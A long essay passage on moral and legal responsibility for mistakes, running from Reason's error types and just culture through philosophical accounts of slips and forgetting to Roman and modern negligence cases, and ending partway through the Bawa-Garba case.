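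Reason's *Human Error* (1990) classifies unsafe acts by what went wrong between the intention and the result. In a slip, the plan is fine but attention fails, as when a nurse reaches for one vial and picks up the one next to it. In a lapse, memory fails, as when she forgets a dose. Philosophers often use "slip" for both. In what Reason calls a mistake, the person does what they meant to but the plan is wrong, as when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a viral infection. The ordinary sense of "mistake" is broader and includes slips and lapses. A violation is a deliberate departure from a safety rule, usually by someone who means no harm, such as a nurse who skips a required check to save time.

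Reason's categories match Bosk's only roughly. Slips are mostly technical errors, Reason's mistakes are mostly judgmental errors, and many violations would count as normative errors. But Reason's categories depend on what the person intended and knew, not on an attending's opinion of a resident's character.

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason used these categories to describe a "just culture", in which staff can report errors safely because everyone knows in advance which conduct will be punished. Investigators first ask whether the person intended the harm, was under the influence of drink or drugs, or knowingly broke a rule, and if they broke one, whether people could follow it in practice. They then apply the substitution test by asking whether a colleague with similar training and experience, in the same situation and knowing only what the person knew at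 the time, would have acted differently. If not, blame is inappropriate, but if so, they ask about gaps in training or selection and any history of unsafe acts.

A nurse on a night shift wants to flush a patient's drip with salt water. She picks up an ampoule of concentrated potassium chloride, which looks almost the same and sits in the next tray, and the patient's heart stops. She doesn't intend any harm, and she is sober. She knowingly breaks the hospital's rule that a second nurse must check every injection, but the only other nurse on the ward is with a patient who can't breathe, so she can't follow the rule without leaving the drip to clot. Whether she is to blame therefore depends on the substitution test, which is whether another nurse with similar training could have made the same mistake in her place.

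Taken literally, the test would make the nurse blameworthy, because if nurses pick up the wrong ampoule once in every 10,000 injections, a comparable nurse would almost certainly have picked up the right one. James Reason's better version is to ask the person's peers whether they could be *sure* that they would not have done something similar. If her colleagues look at the two ampoules and say they could not be sure, the hospital should comfort her and store the potassium elsewhere.

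Suppose instead that the second nurse was free, and that she skipped the check because everyone on the ward skips it at night. She passes the test again, because any of her colleagues would have done the same. It would be unfair to single her out, but that doesn't make skipping the check acceptable. The test compares people with their colleagues, so on a bad ward the standard is low. A nurse who is much clumsier than her colleagues, on the other hand, may fail the test while doing her best, which is why Reason's next question is about training and selection.

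Many hospitals use a simpler scheme by the safety consultant David Marx, which *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?* (Aveling, Parker and Dixon‐Woods, 2015) summarizes. Managers console staff for human error, coach them for at-risk behaviour (such as the habit of skipping the check) and punish them for recklessness. The response depends on the choice, not the result, so a nurse who picked up the same ampoule but read the label in time would get the same treatment as the one whose patient nearly died. This is hard in practice, given how doctors judged the identical cases with different endings.

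The safety researcher Sidney Dekker says in O'Reilly's *Are All Mistakes Equal?*, an extract from one of his books, that technical and normative errors do not exist "out there" and are ways of looking at what people do. This claim seems too strong for the ampoule, since the nurse either knew what was in it or didn't. It is more convincing for the skipped check, which one manager could call at-risk behaviour and another reckless.

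### Whether leniency works

Supporters of just culture also argue that it makes patients safer, because people who fear punishment hide incidents that others could learn from. Dekker (2009), in *Just culture*, cites a 50% drop in incident reports after the prosecution of air traffic controllers involved in a near miss. But the figure only compares reports before and after one event. Clinicians can also be prosecuted, but prosecution is much harsher than anything a hospital manager can do, so the figure may be weak evidence about the effects of milder penalties.

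In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School studied how leadership and relations between colleagues affected drug errors in eight nursing units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more on record. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) presents the puzzle as a choice between a unit with one error in every 500 patient days and a unit that reports ten times as many. Edmondson suspected that the better-led units recorded more errors because their nurses were more willing to talk about them. She sent in an assistant who knew neither the error figures nor her theory, and his ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors.

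A hypothetical example shows how misleading the records could be. A unit that makes 40 errors in 1,000 patient days and records 5% of them has 2 on file, while a unit that makes 25 and records 80% has 20. The second unit looks ten times worse even though it makes fewer errors.

Edmondson's sample of eight units is small, and her result concerns openness, not how many patients came to harm. Turner, Dekker and colleagues (2022) report that a "restorative" just culture, in which investigators ask who was hurt and what they need, improved the experience of the staff involved and the quality of the recommendations. These are improvements in how hospitals investigate incidents, not evidence of fewer injuries. The evidence that punishment discourages reporting is therefore better than the evidence that leniency prevents injuries, although it is hard to see how a hospital could prevent errors it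 never heard about.

### Who gets off too lightly

Critics complain that this approach lets people escape responsibility, but they disagree about who escapes it. Frader and Bosk worry about both individuals and institutions. They argue that if a hospital treats every error as a fault of the system, bad doctors may get through training unnoticed, and that if nobody in particular has to answer for an error, everyone may stop caring about it. The physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, whom Aveling and colleagues cite, rejected no-blame systems as a travesty of justice.

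Dekker has nearly the opposite worry. He told PSNet, a US patient-safety site, that just culture in America usually means a mechanism for holding *employees* accountable. An investigation that starts with what a nurse did may never examine a manager's decision about how many nurses to put on the ward.

A study by Aveling and colleagues gives some support to this. They spent more than 660 hours observing in three English and two African hospitals, and interviewed 126 people. They propose that people are accountable only if they know the standard, have responsibility for meeting it, and have the freedom and resources to do so. Staff often lacked at least one of these. Most clinical areas in the African hospitals had no protocol for prescribing antibiotics, while the English hospitals had so many policies, and changed them so often, that staff said they couldn't keep up. In one of the African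 hospitals, a nurse forgot to give a patient antibiotics before surgery. Consoling her would have been kind but would not have changed the conditions she worked in.

Still, some cases seem to call for blame. Before an operation, the team is supposed to pause for a "Time Out" to confirm that they have the right patient and surgical site. A writer for the Society of Hospital Medicine describes surgeons who always seem to "forget" it, and says that this cries out for accountability. The quotation marks imply that these surgeons remember the pause but can't be bothered with it, which would make their omissions violations. But one of them might really forget every time. Each omission would then be a lapse in Reason's terms, and under Marx's scheme his managers should console him. That would be absurd by the tenth time, even if he had honestly forgotten every time.

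## The duty that was forgotten

A surgeon who has forgotten the pause before an operation nine times knows that he tends to forget it, and could ask a nurse to remind him. It is harder to say whether someone who cares about a duty and forgets it once is to blame.

Suppose a second friend promises to pick a patient up from hospital. She leaves work on time, meaning to go, but starts thinking about a difficult meeting and drives home as she does every evening. In one way she resembles the pianist who played F natural, because she meant to do one thing and did another. But she has also broken a promise, and the patient waits as long as if she had stayed away on purpose.

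### Mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew a distinction in *Intention* (1957) that helps to describe what went wrong. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective has made a mistake in judgment. The mistake is in the record, so he can correct it by changing the word. If the man's own list says "butter" and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in performance, and changing the list wouldn't correct it because the mistake is in what he did.

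The shopper may have made both mistakes, if he bought the margarine because he took it for butter. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, finds a purer case of a mistake in performance in another of Anscombe's examples, in which someone says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. She need not have been wrong about which button was which, since her thumb may have landed in the wrong place. Not every failure to get what is on the list is a mistake in performance. A man who looked for shark tackle in Anscombe's Oxford and came home without it had not made such a mistake, because no shop there sold it. He was more like a friend who sets out for the hospital and finds the road closed.

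Anscombe called mistakes in performance the "rare exception". Amaya thinks they are at least as common as weakness of will, which philosophers have written about far more.

In *Negligence*, Amaya also suggests that we can tell whether somebody lacked knowledge or failed to use it by asking what would have corrected the mistake. If the friend had thought the patient was leaving the hospital the next day, somebody would have had to tell her the correct day. But she knew the day, so a text message saying "hospital!" would have been enough.

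### Two ways to slip

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention controls what a person does. In his example, someone who intends in the morning to have a milkshake at lunch will normally just order one when lunchtime comes. Amaya objects that the intention must also come to mind at the right moment, while the person is busy with other things, and describes two ways this can fail.

In the first case, the woman who intended to get a milkshake sees a good deal on a meal with a soda and orders that, without remembering the milkshake. In the second, she leaves the office thinking about a paper she is writing and goes out of habit to the salad bar where she usually eats. She hasn't changed her mind in either case. Amaya calls both slips, though Reason's classification would count the first as a lapse of memory. The friend who drove home made the second kind of slip.

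Habit can also take over in much graver circumstances. Amaya's *Out of Habit* discusses the death of Oscar Grant, whom the police officer Johannes Mehserle shot on a station platform in Oakland, California, on 1 January 2009. Mehserle had warned Grant that he would use his taser, but then drew his gun. He wore the gun on his right side and the taser on his left. Prosecutors argued that nobody could confuse two weapons that felt so different and needed such different movements. The defence replied that Mehserle had practised for many hours with the gun and only a few with the taser. A court convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to two years in prison.

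Amaya accepts that this was a slip, though with some caution about what anyone can know of Mehserle's state of mind. If so, lack of skill doesn't explain it. His movements were quick and well coordinated, and he would probably have moved in much the same way if he had meant to shoot. He drew the gun at the wrong time because of the same training that had made him good at drawing it.

But this isn't a clear case of a good intention gone wrong. Some witnesses said that Grant had been cooperating, in which case even using the taser would have been unlawful. To find out whether people can deserve blame for a slip alone, we need a case in which the person had no other fault.

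### The child in the car

Since 1998, an average of 37 children a year have died of heatstroke in the United States after a parent forgot them in a hot car, according to figures in *Responsibility for Forgetting*, by Murray, Murray and colleagues. The parent is usually on the way to work and has broken their routine by taking the child along.

Imagine a father whose wife normally takes their daughter to day care. One summer morning she has an early meeting, so he agrees to do it. The girl falls asleep in the back seat. He starts thinking about a problem at work, drives there by his usual route, parks and goes inside. By the time he remembers her, she has died. He loved his daughter, he had planned to drop her off, and he never decided to do anything else.

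In "No Excuses" (2014), Amaya and the philosopher John Doris built an argument on mistakes of this kind, whose first premise is that people sometimes break moral norms through mistakes in performance. Wallace might object that the father never chose to leave his daughter in the car. But Sliwa's point about promises also applies to a parent's duty, which is to keep the child safe and not just to choose to do so.

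The second premise is that it often seems reasonable to hold such people responsible. The hot-car cases give this only uncertain support. Amaya reports that the public responds with everything from anger to pity, that prosecutors never charge some parents, and that sentences for the others range from a year's probation to 15 years in prison.

A less terrible example supports the premise better. Annie invites a friend to lunch, and he warns her that he is allergic to peanuts. On the day, she is running late, forgets the warning and fries the chicken in peanut oil. Amaya suggests that the friend might not be angry, but would think his allergic reaction was her fault and expect her to feel bad about it. Annie would probably feel guilty and want to make it up to him. That seems right, and nobody expects as much of a pianist who makes a mistake.

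The third premise is that the usual theory of blame can't explain this. On that theory, people deserve blame when their conduct shows a moral defect and they have no excuse. The father's conduct shows no such defect. Adding that he has no excuse doesn't help, because the pianist may have no excuse for the F natural either, and nobody thinks that makes the pianist blameworthy.

According to a summary published by the Universidad de los Andes, where Amaya teaches, Amaya and Doris conclude that we should be pluralists about responsibility. On this view, people can be responsible for what they do on more than one kind of basis. Other philosophers have tried to explain responsibility on a single basis, either by denying that the person is to blame or by finding a fault that Amaya and Doris missed.

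### Looking for an earlier fault

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that it is unreasonable to expect people to act against what they believe. On their view, someone who does wrong in ignorance is blameworthy only if the ignorance results from an earlier fault that they committed knowingly.

*In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a case that fits this pattern. A lifeguard slips out of her training for ten minutes to smoke, knowing she might miss something important. She misses the instructions for reviving infants. Later she pulls a drowning baby from a pool and gives it the treatment meant for adults, and the baby dies. She is plainly to blame for leaving the class, but even philosophers who look for earlier faults disagree about whether she is also to blame for failing to save the baby. Holly Smith says the lifeguard isn't, because she was trying to save it. Goodrich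 thinks she is, at least to some degree.

Suppose the day-care centre had offered to phone parents whenever a child didn't arrive, and the father had declined because the calls annoyed him, although he knew he was absent-minded. He would then deserve blame for that earlier decision. But the father in the original story made no such decision, and Amaya notes that critics have found many ordinary cases of negligence that involve no earlier blameworthy act. Rosen and Zimmerman would have to say that the father in the original story is blameless.

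Many people could accept that about the father, who has suffered enough, but it is harder to accept about the friend who drove home. She did not knowingly take a risk, so on this view the patient would have no more reason to blame her than if the road had been closed.

Even when there is an earlier fault, it may not explain blame for the slip. If two fathers decline the phone calls and only one later forgets his child, they were equally reckless. Amaya objects that tracing theories end up blaming people only for their recklessness, so that what they later did in ignorance adds nothing to their blame.

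The theory also doesn't quite fit the father's state of mind. He had no false belief about whose turn it was, so expecting him to stop at day care didn't require him to act against his beliefs. Rosen and Zimmerman could reply that a belief is no use if it doesn't come to mind. That may be true, but they would need an argument about attention as well as one about ignorance.

*On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (2018) draws on psychological research to argue that people can take deliberate steps to forget things. If a man pushes away every thought of his sick aunt until he no longer remembers to visit her, she can fairly blame him. The father, by contrast, had done nothing to put his daughter out of his mind.

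### Reading the slip as a lack of care

People who forget something important often hear that they would have remembered if they had really cared. Philosophers such as Nomy Arpaly and Angela Smith have developed this thought more carefully, arguing that people deserve blame for unwitting wrongs that reveal how little something matters to them.

Amaya tests the idea on the case of Randy, who has promised to buy groceries for his wife's party but drives straight home, thinking about work. Perhaps he forgot because the party was a low priority for him, which his wife would be hurt to learn. Or perhaps he cared about it as much as anyone would, and the familiar road set off his usual routine. The groceries are missing either way, so his wife can't tell from that which explanation is right.

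The same is true of the father. Sigmund Freud thought that slips came from unconscious motives, and a Freudian might look for hidden resentment of the child. Amaya thinks such explanations usually rest on thin evidence, because the supposed motive shows up nowhere else in the person's life. There is better evidence for the father's habit of driving straight to work, which he does every weekday.

A lack of care can still explain some lapses. The chapter *The Problem of Pure Negligence* argues that actions arising from unconscious bias show ill will, since almost any causal link between the ill will and the action is enough. If a nurse kept forgetting the painkillers of patients from one ethnic group, those patients could reasonably resent it, even if she had never noticed the pattern. This explains why we should blame the nurse but gives us no reason to blame the father.

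Some philosophers who tie blame to caring accept that people aren't to blame for some cases of forgetting. Chandra Sripada describes a grandmother who forgets to call her grandson on his birthday, even though somebody mentions the date while she is playing cards. He says she isn't morally responsible for forgetting.

Most people probably wouldn't excuse her so easily. In a series of studies, Murray and colleagues found that people hold others responsible for some of their forgetting. Participants' judgments depended on how much stress the forgetful person was under, but not on how much that person cared about what they had forgotten.

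This counts against the view that ordinary blame is a response to a lack of care, but it may not apply to the father. Murray and colleagues chose stories in which nobody had a duty to care, and left out cases such as a parent neglecting a child. A parent who didn't care would surely be blamed more than this father.

### An ability that went unused

Randolph Clarke and others base blame on what the person was able to do. On this view, the father is blameworthy, even though he was unaware of doing wrong, because he had the capacity to remember his daughter and didn't use it. Amaya explains why this can seem fair. Someone who lacks the competence to meet a standard can complain that we are asking too much, but someone who slips has fallen short of what they themselves knew and intended.

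It also explains why stress should matter, since stress makes it harder to keep several things in mind. *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports more recent evidence consistent with this, from seven experiments with 6,181 participants. People who explained a failure by saying "I forgot" usually received more blame than they otherwise would have, because others thought they could and should have prevented the forgetting. Forgetting reduced blame only when it seemed hard to prevent, such as when the person had made an effort to remember or had a cognitive impairment.

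Baggio's penalty showed that failing to use an ability isn't enough for blame. But Baggio had no duty to score, whereas the father had a duty to get his daughter out of the car. So perhaps people deserve blame when they fail to carry out a duty that they are able to carry out.

Blaming everyone who fails in a duty they had the ability to fulfil would be too harsh on the surgeon who concentrated. She had a duty to tie a knot that held, and if she had tied thousands that did, she evidently had the ability. The difference seems to be that she was already using her ability as well as she could, while the father wasn't using his at all. Telling the surgeon to pay attention to the knot would have made no difference, but reminding the father about day care would have saved the girl.

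But nobody said the word, and the father couldn't decide to remember, because he didn't know he was forgetting. Parents can prepare, for instance by always putting a bag they need at work next to the child's seat. Amaya suggests that if blaming people for negligence changes how they behave, it probably does so through habits like this. Whether it is fair to blame a father who hadn't thought of the bag depends on how obvious the danger was beforehand.

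People are bad at judging afterwards how foreseeable an outcome was. Amaya cites research on hindsight bias, which shows that people rate an outcome as having been more likely once they know it happened. Anyone who hears about the father already knows the girl died, so they are liable to overestimate how easily he could have foreseen her death.

Clarke's answer therefore works best for Annie and for the friend who drove home. Each had a duty to a particular person and could easily have set a reminder. Both owe an apology, and the people they let down would have some reason to be annoyed at not getting one. The father had a far more serious duty, but he may deserve less blame than the size of the disaster suggests.

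### Well-meaning people who handle others badly

A reminder would have helped the father and the friend, but some well-meaning people need more than that. In *Moral Incompetence*, Morton (2006) argues that kind, brave and responsible people can still be prone to bungling certain moral situations.

One example is Ruth, a professor who has to tell a student, Sam, that he has passed an oral exam but that most of the examiners don't think he is suited to research. She owes him the truth, told as gently as she can. She tells him bluntly, sees that he is upset, assures him that the department will support him if he applies to law school, and then remembers that she has a class to teach. Sam becomes dangerously depressed. Morton adds that this keeps happening and that Ruth never notices, because she is so sure of her good intentions that she pays little attention to the results.

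George, another of Morton's characters, promises each of two candidates for the same job to recommend that person as the best. He wants to help both, but he lacks the sense of trouble ahead that would have kept most people from making the second promise.

Morton compares moral competence to riding a unicycle. Some people with good balance and coordination can't ride one because they can't combine the two in the right way. Similarly, someone may be intelligent and generally good with people but unable to combine those abilities when the truth will hurt. People learn to do this partly by watching others handle hard situations and building a stock of examples, much as chess players learn combinations. Morton thinks there is a case for saying that some of these failings are more common in people with high moral ambitions.

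By Aristotle's test, Ruth's clumsiness is a failure of skill rather than the lack of a virtue such as tact, even though she showed it while carrying out a duty. If we learned that she had hurt Sam on purpose, we would think better of her ability to judge how he would take the news and much worse of her character.

So whether someone failed in skill or in duty does not determine whether she is blameworthy. The first time Ruth broke bad news badly, she failed to give a student the gentleness she owed him, but she may have deserved no more blame than a resident who ties a poor knot. The friend who drove home had all the skill she needed and no ill will, but she still owes an apology.

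Ruth's position changes once several students have left her office in tears. She may be no better at breaking bad news than before, and may be trying just as hard. But by then she had good reason to ask a colleague who knew Sam to talk to him, and she could have done so.

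## When the law treats lack of skill as fault

Ruth's mistake was to go on breaking bad news herself once she had reason to know how badly she did it. Gaius, a Roman jurist of the second century, made a similar point about muleteers. He thought that a muleteer who lacked the skill or strength to hold his bolting mules should still pay if they trampled another man's slave to death.

The slave's owner would have sued under the *lex Aquilia*, a statute of about 286 BC on the wrongful killing of slaves and livestock. According to Klausberger (2022), in *Is iniuria autem occidere intellegitur, cuius dolo aut culpa id acciderit*, Gaius taught that a killing was wrongful only if it came from ill intent or fault, and that someone who did damage by pure chance owed nothing. The muleteer meant no harm and could not stop the mules once they had bolted, so it isn't obvious what his fault was.

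Gaius answered that nobody should take on a task if he knows, or ought to know, that his weakness could make him a danger to others. On Klausberger's reading, the muleteer was at fault for taking the mules out at all, not for being weak or unskilled. German lawyers call this *Einlassungsfahrlässigkeit*, negligence in taking something on.

The emperor Justinian's sixth-century law textbook stated more generally that lack of skill also counts as fault (*imperitia quoque culpae adnumeratur*). *At the Origins of Medical Liability in the West* (Dursi, 2025) quotes the textbook's example of a surgeon who kills a slave by operating badly or giving the wrong drug. Just before this, the textbook mentions a surgeon who operates and then neglects the aftercare. Bosk's attendings would have forgiven a trainee for the bad operation and perhaps dismissed one for the neglect, but in Rome both surgeons had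 to compensate the slave's owner.

### Whether the fault lies in taking on the task

Gaius's explanation works well for people who offer their services. The jurist Celsus, discussed in *The nature of the mule* (Du Plessis, 2022), said that someone hired to pasture calves, or to mend or polish something, must answer for his lack of skill because he took the job "as an expert". A gem cutter had to pay if a stone shattered because he was unskilled, but not if it shattered because of a flaw, unless he had agreed to bear that risk too.

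The muleteer had made no agreement with the dead slave's owner. But du Plessis points out that Romans believed mules were too fierce for an ordinary person to control, so anyone who took them out without training was running a well-known risk.

This explanation is harder to apply to other muleteers. A man who has driven mules safely for twenty years may one day misjudge a steep street. He had every reason to think he was up to the job, so it is hard to fault him for taking it on. Another muleteer may be a slave whose master ordered him to drive. In one text that du Plessis quotes, a master who hires out a slave as a mule driver has to answer for having chosen that slave. The fault then lies with the master, who had a choice, and not with the driver.

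Klausberger also considers the case from the side of the person who suffered the loss. On this view, the owner of the dead slave has no reason to care how able the muleteer was. Anyone who takes up a dangerous activity guarantees to the public that he has the skill for it, so the man with twenty years' experience has to pay like everyone else. Martin, whom du Plessis quotes, found that the jurists tended to judge a worker's performance by external criteria rather than by the individual's fault.

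Gaius's words support the first reading. He argued that it was not unfair to hold a weak man liable, because the man should have known better than to take the job. But he also held people liable when they merely *ought* to have known, and Klausberger accepts that this shifts attention from what the individual could do to what the job requires.

### Mrs Weston's incompetent best

A learner driver is a harder case for Gaius because she has to drive before she is good at it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English case, Lavinia Weston was having driving lessons from a friend, Eric Nettleship, an experienced driver but not a professional instructor. He had agreed to teach her only after checking her insurance. According to the law-student site E-lawresources, Mr Nettleship told Mrs Weston to straighten the wheel after a bend, but she panicked and didn't. He grabbed the handbrake and tried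 to straighten the wheel himself, but the car mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post, and he fractured his knee.

The trial judge held that Mr Nettleship had accepted the risk, and dismissed his claim. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Denning said that knowing about a risk, or even being willing to run it, was not the same as agreeing to give up any claim for the injury. By asking about the insurance, Mr Nettleship had shown that he was not agreeing to give up his claim.

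The court also had to decide what standard of driving Mrs Weston owed him, and its three judges reasoned differently. Denning said that a learner's "incompetent best is not good enough". She had to drive as well as a skilled and careful driver, whether the person she injured was a pedestrian, a passenger or her instructor. He added that a learner is not morally at fault but is legally liable because she is insured and the risk should fall on her.

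Lord Justice Salmon rejected part of this. He accepted that a learner owes the ordinary standard to people in the street, but he thought she doesn't normally owe it to an instructor who knows she lacks the skill. He found for Mr Nettleship only because of the conversation about insurance, in which he thought Mrs Weston had accepted responsibility for injuries caused by her poor driving.

Lord Justice Megaw's reasons were more practical. If a learner owed less care to people who knew she was a learner, courts would have to work out how much less, and they would face the same question about young surgeons and newly qualified solicitors. He preferred a single standard to "the vagaries of a fluctuating standard".

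Mr Nettleship didn't recover everything. The court found that he and Mrs Weston shared responsibility for the crash, and it halved his damages.

### Jesse McNeilly and the piece of tyre

Australian judges at first took a view closer to Salmon's. In *Cook v Cook* (1986), the High Court of Australia held that a passenger who agrees to supervise an inexperienced driver can expect only the care of an inexperienced driver. Judges then had to distinguish the mistakes a learner makes through inexperience from those he makes through additional carelessness.

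Paul Imbree's case showed how hard this was. On a trip through the Northern Territory, he let Jesse McNeilly, a friend of his son's, drive his four-wheel drive along a gravel road. Jesse was sixteen and had no learner's permit. He steered right to avoid a piece of tyre on the road. Imbree shouted at him to brake, but Jesse turned sharply left and accelerated, and the car rolled over. The crash left Imbree tetraplegic.

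One trial judge and three appeal judges applied the rule from *Cook* and reached four different results. The trial judge thought Jesse had been careless to steer round the tyre. Two appeal judges thought the carelessness lay in swerving off the road, and one of them thought the acceleration was careless too. The third appeal judge thought Jesse had done nothing worse than one could expect of such an inexperienced driver.

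In *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), the High Court of Australia overruled *Cook*. The judges pointed out that other passengers usually know that the driver is a learner, and other road users can see the L-plates, yet nobody had suggested that a learner could drive less carefully towards them. Under *Cook*, a learner who injured two passengers in the same swerve could breach a duty to one but not to the one who was supervising.

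The judges still took Imbree's role into account, but in deciding whether he had looked after his own safety. He should have told Jesse to drive straight over the tyre, and to do nothing sudden on a dirt road. They therefore restored the trial judge's 30% reduction to his damages, which the trial judge had put at more than 9.5 million Australian dollars before the reduction.

Chief Justice Gleeson noted that nobody in either case had accused the learner of negligence in taking the wheel. He accepted that a person could be so incompetent that driving at all would be negligent, but Jesse had already driven several times on the trip without trouble. So Gaius's explanation can't be why Jesse or Mrs Weston had to pay. If it were wrong to drive on a road before becoming competent, nobody could learn to drive on one without doing wrong.

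### A standard that ignores ability

The legal standard for drivers resembles the standard for pianists in that neither depends on a person's experience or effort. A wrong note is equally wrong whether a six-year-old or a concert pianist plays it, and a swerve falls equally far below the standard whether the driver is a learner or has driven a taxi for thirty years.

But a court can't conclude that a driver was negligent just because the car hit a lamp post, whereas we can tell that a note is wrong just by comparing it with the score. If a sound tyre bursts without warning, a driver may hit the post despite doing everything a reasonable driver would have done. Similarly, if a surgeon was concentrating and her knot still slipped, the slip alone would not prove negligence. Her patient would have to show that a reasonably competent surgeon would not have tied the knot that way.

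Courts expect less of children and more of specialists, but they refuse to adjust the standard to the individual. Gleeson listed age, skill, alertness, health and temperament among the things that affect how well someone drives. Some of these can change within an hour, so a standard that followed them would change too.

The standard is much like a standard of correctness, yet courts call falling below it a breach of *duty*. The reason seems to be that other people are exposed to the result. Gleeson wrote that by choosing to drive, Jesse took on the capacity to kill or seriously injure his passengers, and with it the legal responsibility. A musician's wrong note poses no such danger to the audience. The rule that a learner must straighten the wheel after a bend is a rule of skill, but when she has a passenger, following it is also part of what she owes him.

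This counts against the idea that a mistake wrongs nobody. Mrs Weston's panic was clearly a mistake, and the judges held that she had breached a duty to Mr Nettleship. It also limits the idea that learners need room to make mistakes. The law allows them to practise on public roads, but the people they injure don't have to bear the losses.

### Who should bear the loss

Denning's remark about insurance suggests that this has little to do with blame. Somebody has to bear the cost of a broken knee, and it is better for an insurance company to bear it than for Mr Nettleship to. *Video Three Exploration*, a University of Cambridge teaching note on the case, asks what judges are telling drivers who couldn't have done better when they find them at fault. It suggests that such fault "is not about them personally". Gleeson also observed that a negligent driver has to pay for all the harm, however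 slight the moral culpability, and that few motorists could afford to pay for the harm a moment's inattention can cause.

If the law aimed only to share out losses, though, it would be strange to require fault. An insured driver who injures someone while driving impeccably owes nothing, although the victim is just as badly hurt and the insurer just as able to pay. According to the Cambridge note, Germany has compensated many road victims without proof of fault for over a hundred years, and a Royal Commission recommended a no-fault scheme for England in 1978. England never adopted one, although such schemes also save money on lawyers.

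Gleeson also objected that insurance covers a liability the driver already has, so it can't be the reason she has it. Otherwise a learner would owe less care in any activity for which the law didn't require insurance. He thought the explanation probably ran the other way, and that drivers have to insure themselves because they can do so much harm. Justice Kirby agreed with the result in *Imbree* but disagreed with Gleeson about insurance, and thought judges should say openly that compulsory insurance had influenced the standard of care.

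The alternative is that people have a real duty to be competent before they expose others to risk. This fits the muleteer who should have known his limits and the surgeon who tries an operation she has never learned. It doesn't fit a supervised learner driver, who is allowed on the road because she isn't competent yet.

A more modest duty fits Mrs Weston better. People may practise a dangerous skill before they have mastered it, but they must answer to anyone they injure by falling short of the ordinary standard. This is close to the guarantee that Klausberger describes. The duty explains why the claim was against Mrs Weston and not against whoever had the best insurance. It also explains why Mr Nettleship could expect compensation, and probably an apology, without having much reason to resent her.

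Being unable to do something seems to excuse a person from blame, but somebody still has a claim against them. One could object that nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. On that view, if Mrs Weston couldn't help panicking, she had no duty to keep calm, and the judges were using the word "duty" for something else. But the friend who set out for the hospital and found the road closed couldn't keep the promise either, and still failed to do what they had promised.

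### When negligence becomes a crime

Liability is easier to separate from blame when the penalty is money that an insurer will pay than when it is prison. A criminal court had convicted Mrs Weston of driving without due care and attention, using a standard that ignored her inexperience, but that is a minor offence. For serious crimes, as the Cambridge note explains, English courts normally ask what the defendant intended or foresaw.

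Manslaughter by gross negligence is an exception. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist was looking after a patient during an eye operation when the oxygen tube became disconnected. He failed to notice obvious signs that the patient had stopped breathing, and the patient's heart stopped. The anaesthetist accepted that he had been negligent but denied committing a crime.

Lord Mackay held in the House of Lords that a jury must decide whether the defendant breached a duty of care to the victim, by the ordinary rules of negligence, and whether the breach caused the death. If so, the jury must consider whether, given the risk of death, the conduct was so bad in all the circumstances that it amounted to a crime. Mackay admitted that this test was circular to some extent, since it tells jurors to convict if they think the conduct was bad enough to be a crime. But he thought that trying to specify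 how bad it must be would achieve only "a spurious precision".

Two junior doctors challenged the circularity in the Court of Appeal in *Misra & Anor, R v* (2004). Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava had cared for Sean Phillips, a healthy 31-year-old, after a routine knee operation. His wound became infected, and by midday on the Saturday his pulse was 145 and his blood pressure 89/55. His blood test results reached the hospital computer that evening, but neither doctor ever looked at them or asked a senior colleague for help. Phillips died of toxic shock. The doctors' lawyers argued that if jurors could decide what counted as a crime, nobody could know the law in advance, which would violate the European Convention on Human Rights.

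The judges replied that a jury decides only whether the negligence was gross. If it was, it was a crime, and the jury doesn't have to decide separately whether it was criminal. They added that juries also have to decide, without a formula, whether people acted dishonestly or used reasonable force.

This deals with the worry that jurors are making up an extra ingredient of the offence. It is less helpful to a juror who wants to know how negligent someone must be to count as grossly negligent. The comparison with dishonesty also seems a little weak, because most jurors have met many dishonest people but have never treated an infection.

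A manslaughter trial leaves more room for excuses than a claim for damages. When the Court of Appeal heard Adomako's case, it also heard appeals by two other doctors, Prentice and Sullman, and quashed their convictions because the jury had not been asked to consider their excuses. A defendant's state of mind can also matter. In *Misra*, the judges said that a jury may convict without any evidence about it, but that any such evidence will often be critical.

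It is less clear what state of mind the jury should look for. The trial judge in *Misra* told jurors that even very serious mistakes were "nowhere near enough", and that the doctors had to have shown indifference to an obviously serious risk to the patient's life. Yet both doctors said they had done their best and had not realised how ill Phillips was. If that was true, they weren't indifferent in the way the surgeon who shrugged at her knot was. "Indifference" would then describe how their treatment looked rather than what they felt about him.

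An older case suggests that a jury can convict for either kind of failing. In 1807 Lord Ellenborough told a jury that a man who delivered babies could be guilty only if he had shown "the grossest ignorance or the most criminal inattention". Inattention may be a fault of will, but gross ignorance is a lack of ability. The most natural reason for punishing it is the one Gaius gave, that somebody so ignorant should have left the job to others.

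### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Neither reason fits the best-known recent case very well. On 18 February 2011 Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee in children's medicine, was the most senior junior doctor on duty in an admissions unit at the Leicester Royal Infirmary. Jack Adcock, who was six and had Down's syndrome, arrived at about 10.15 in the morning, limp and unresponsive. She treated him for a stomach infection and dehydration, but he had pneumonia, which had caused septic shock. He died that evening.

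The Court of Appeal's *Bawa-Garba v GMC* (2018) sets out what Dr Bawa-Garba missed. An X-ray of her patient, Jack, taken at noon showed pneumonia, but she didn't look at it until three. She didn't act properly on blood results that pointed to infection and organ failure. At 4.30 she told a consultant about the pneumonia and one abnormal blood result, but said Jack was much better, and when she spoke to him again at 6.30 she raised no concerns. A prosecution expert said any competent junior doctor would have recognised shock, while a defence expert said the signs were subtle.

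She had also recently come back from 14 months of maternity leave, and this was her first shift in an acute setting. She worked for 12 or 13 hours without a break. The computer system had failed, so the blood results took more than five hours to reach her. A nurse didn't tell her that Jack's temperature had gone up, and the antibiotics she prescribed at three o'clock reached him an hour late.

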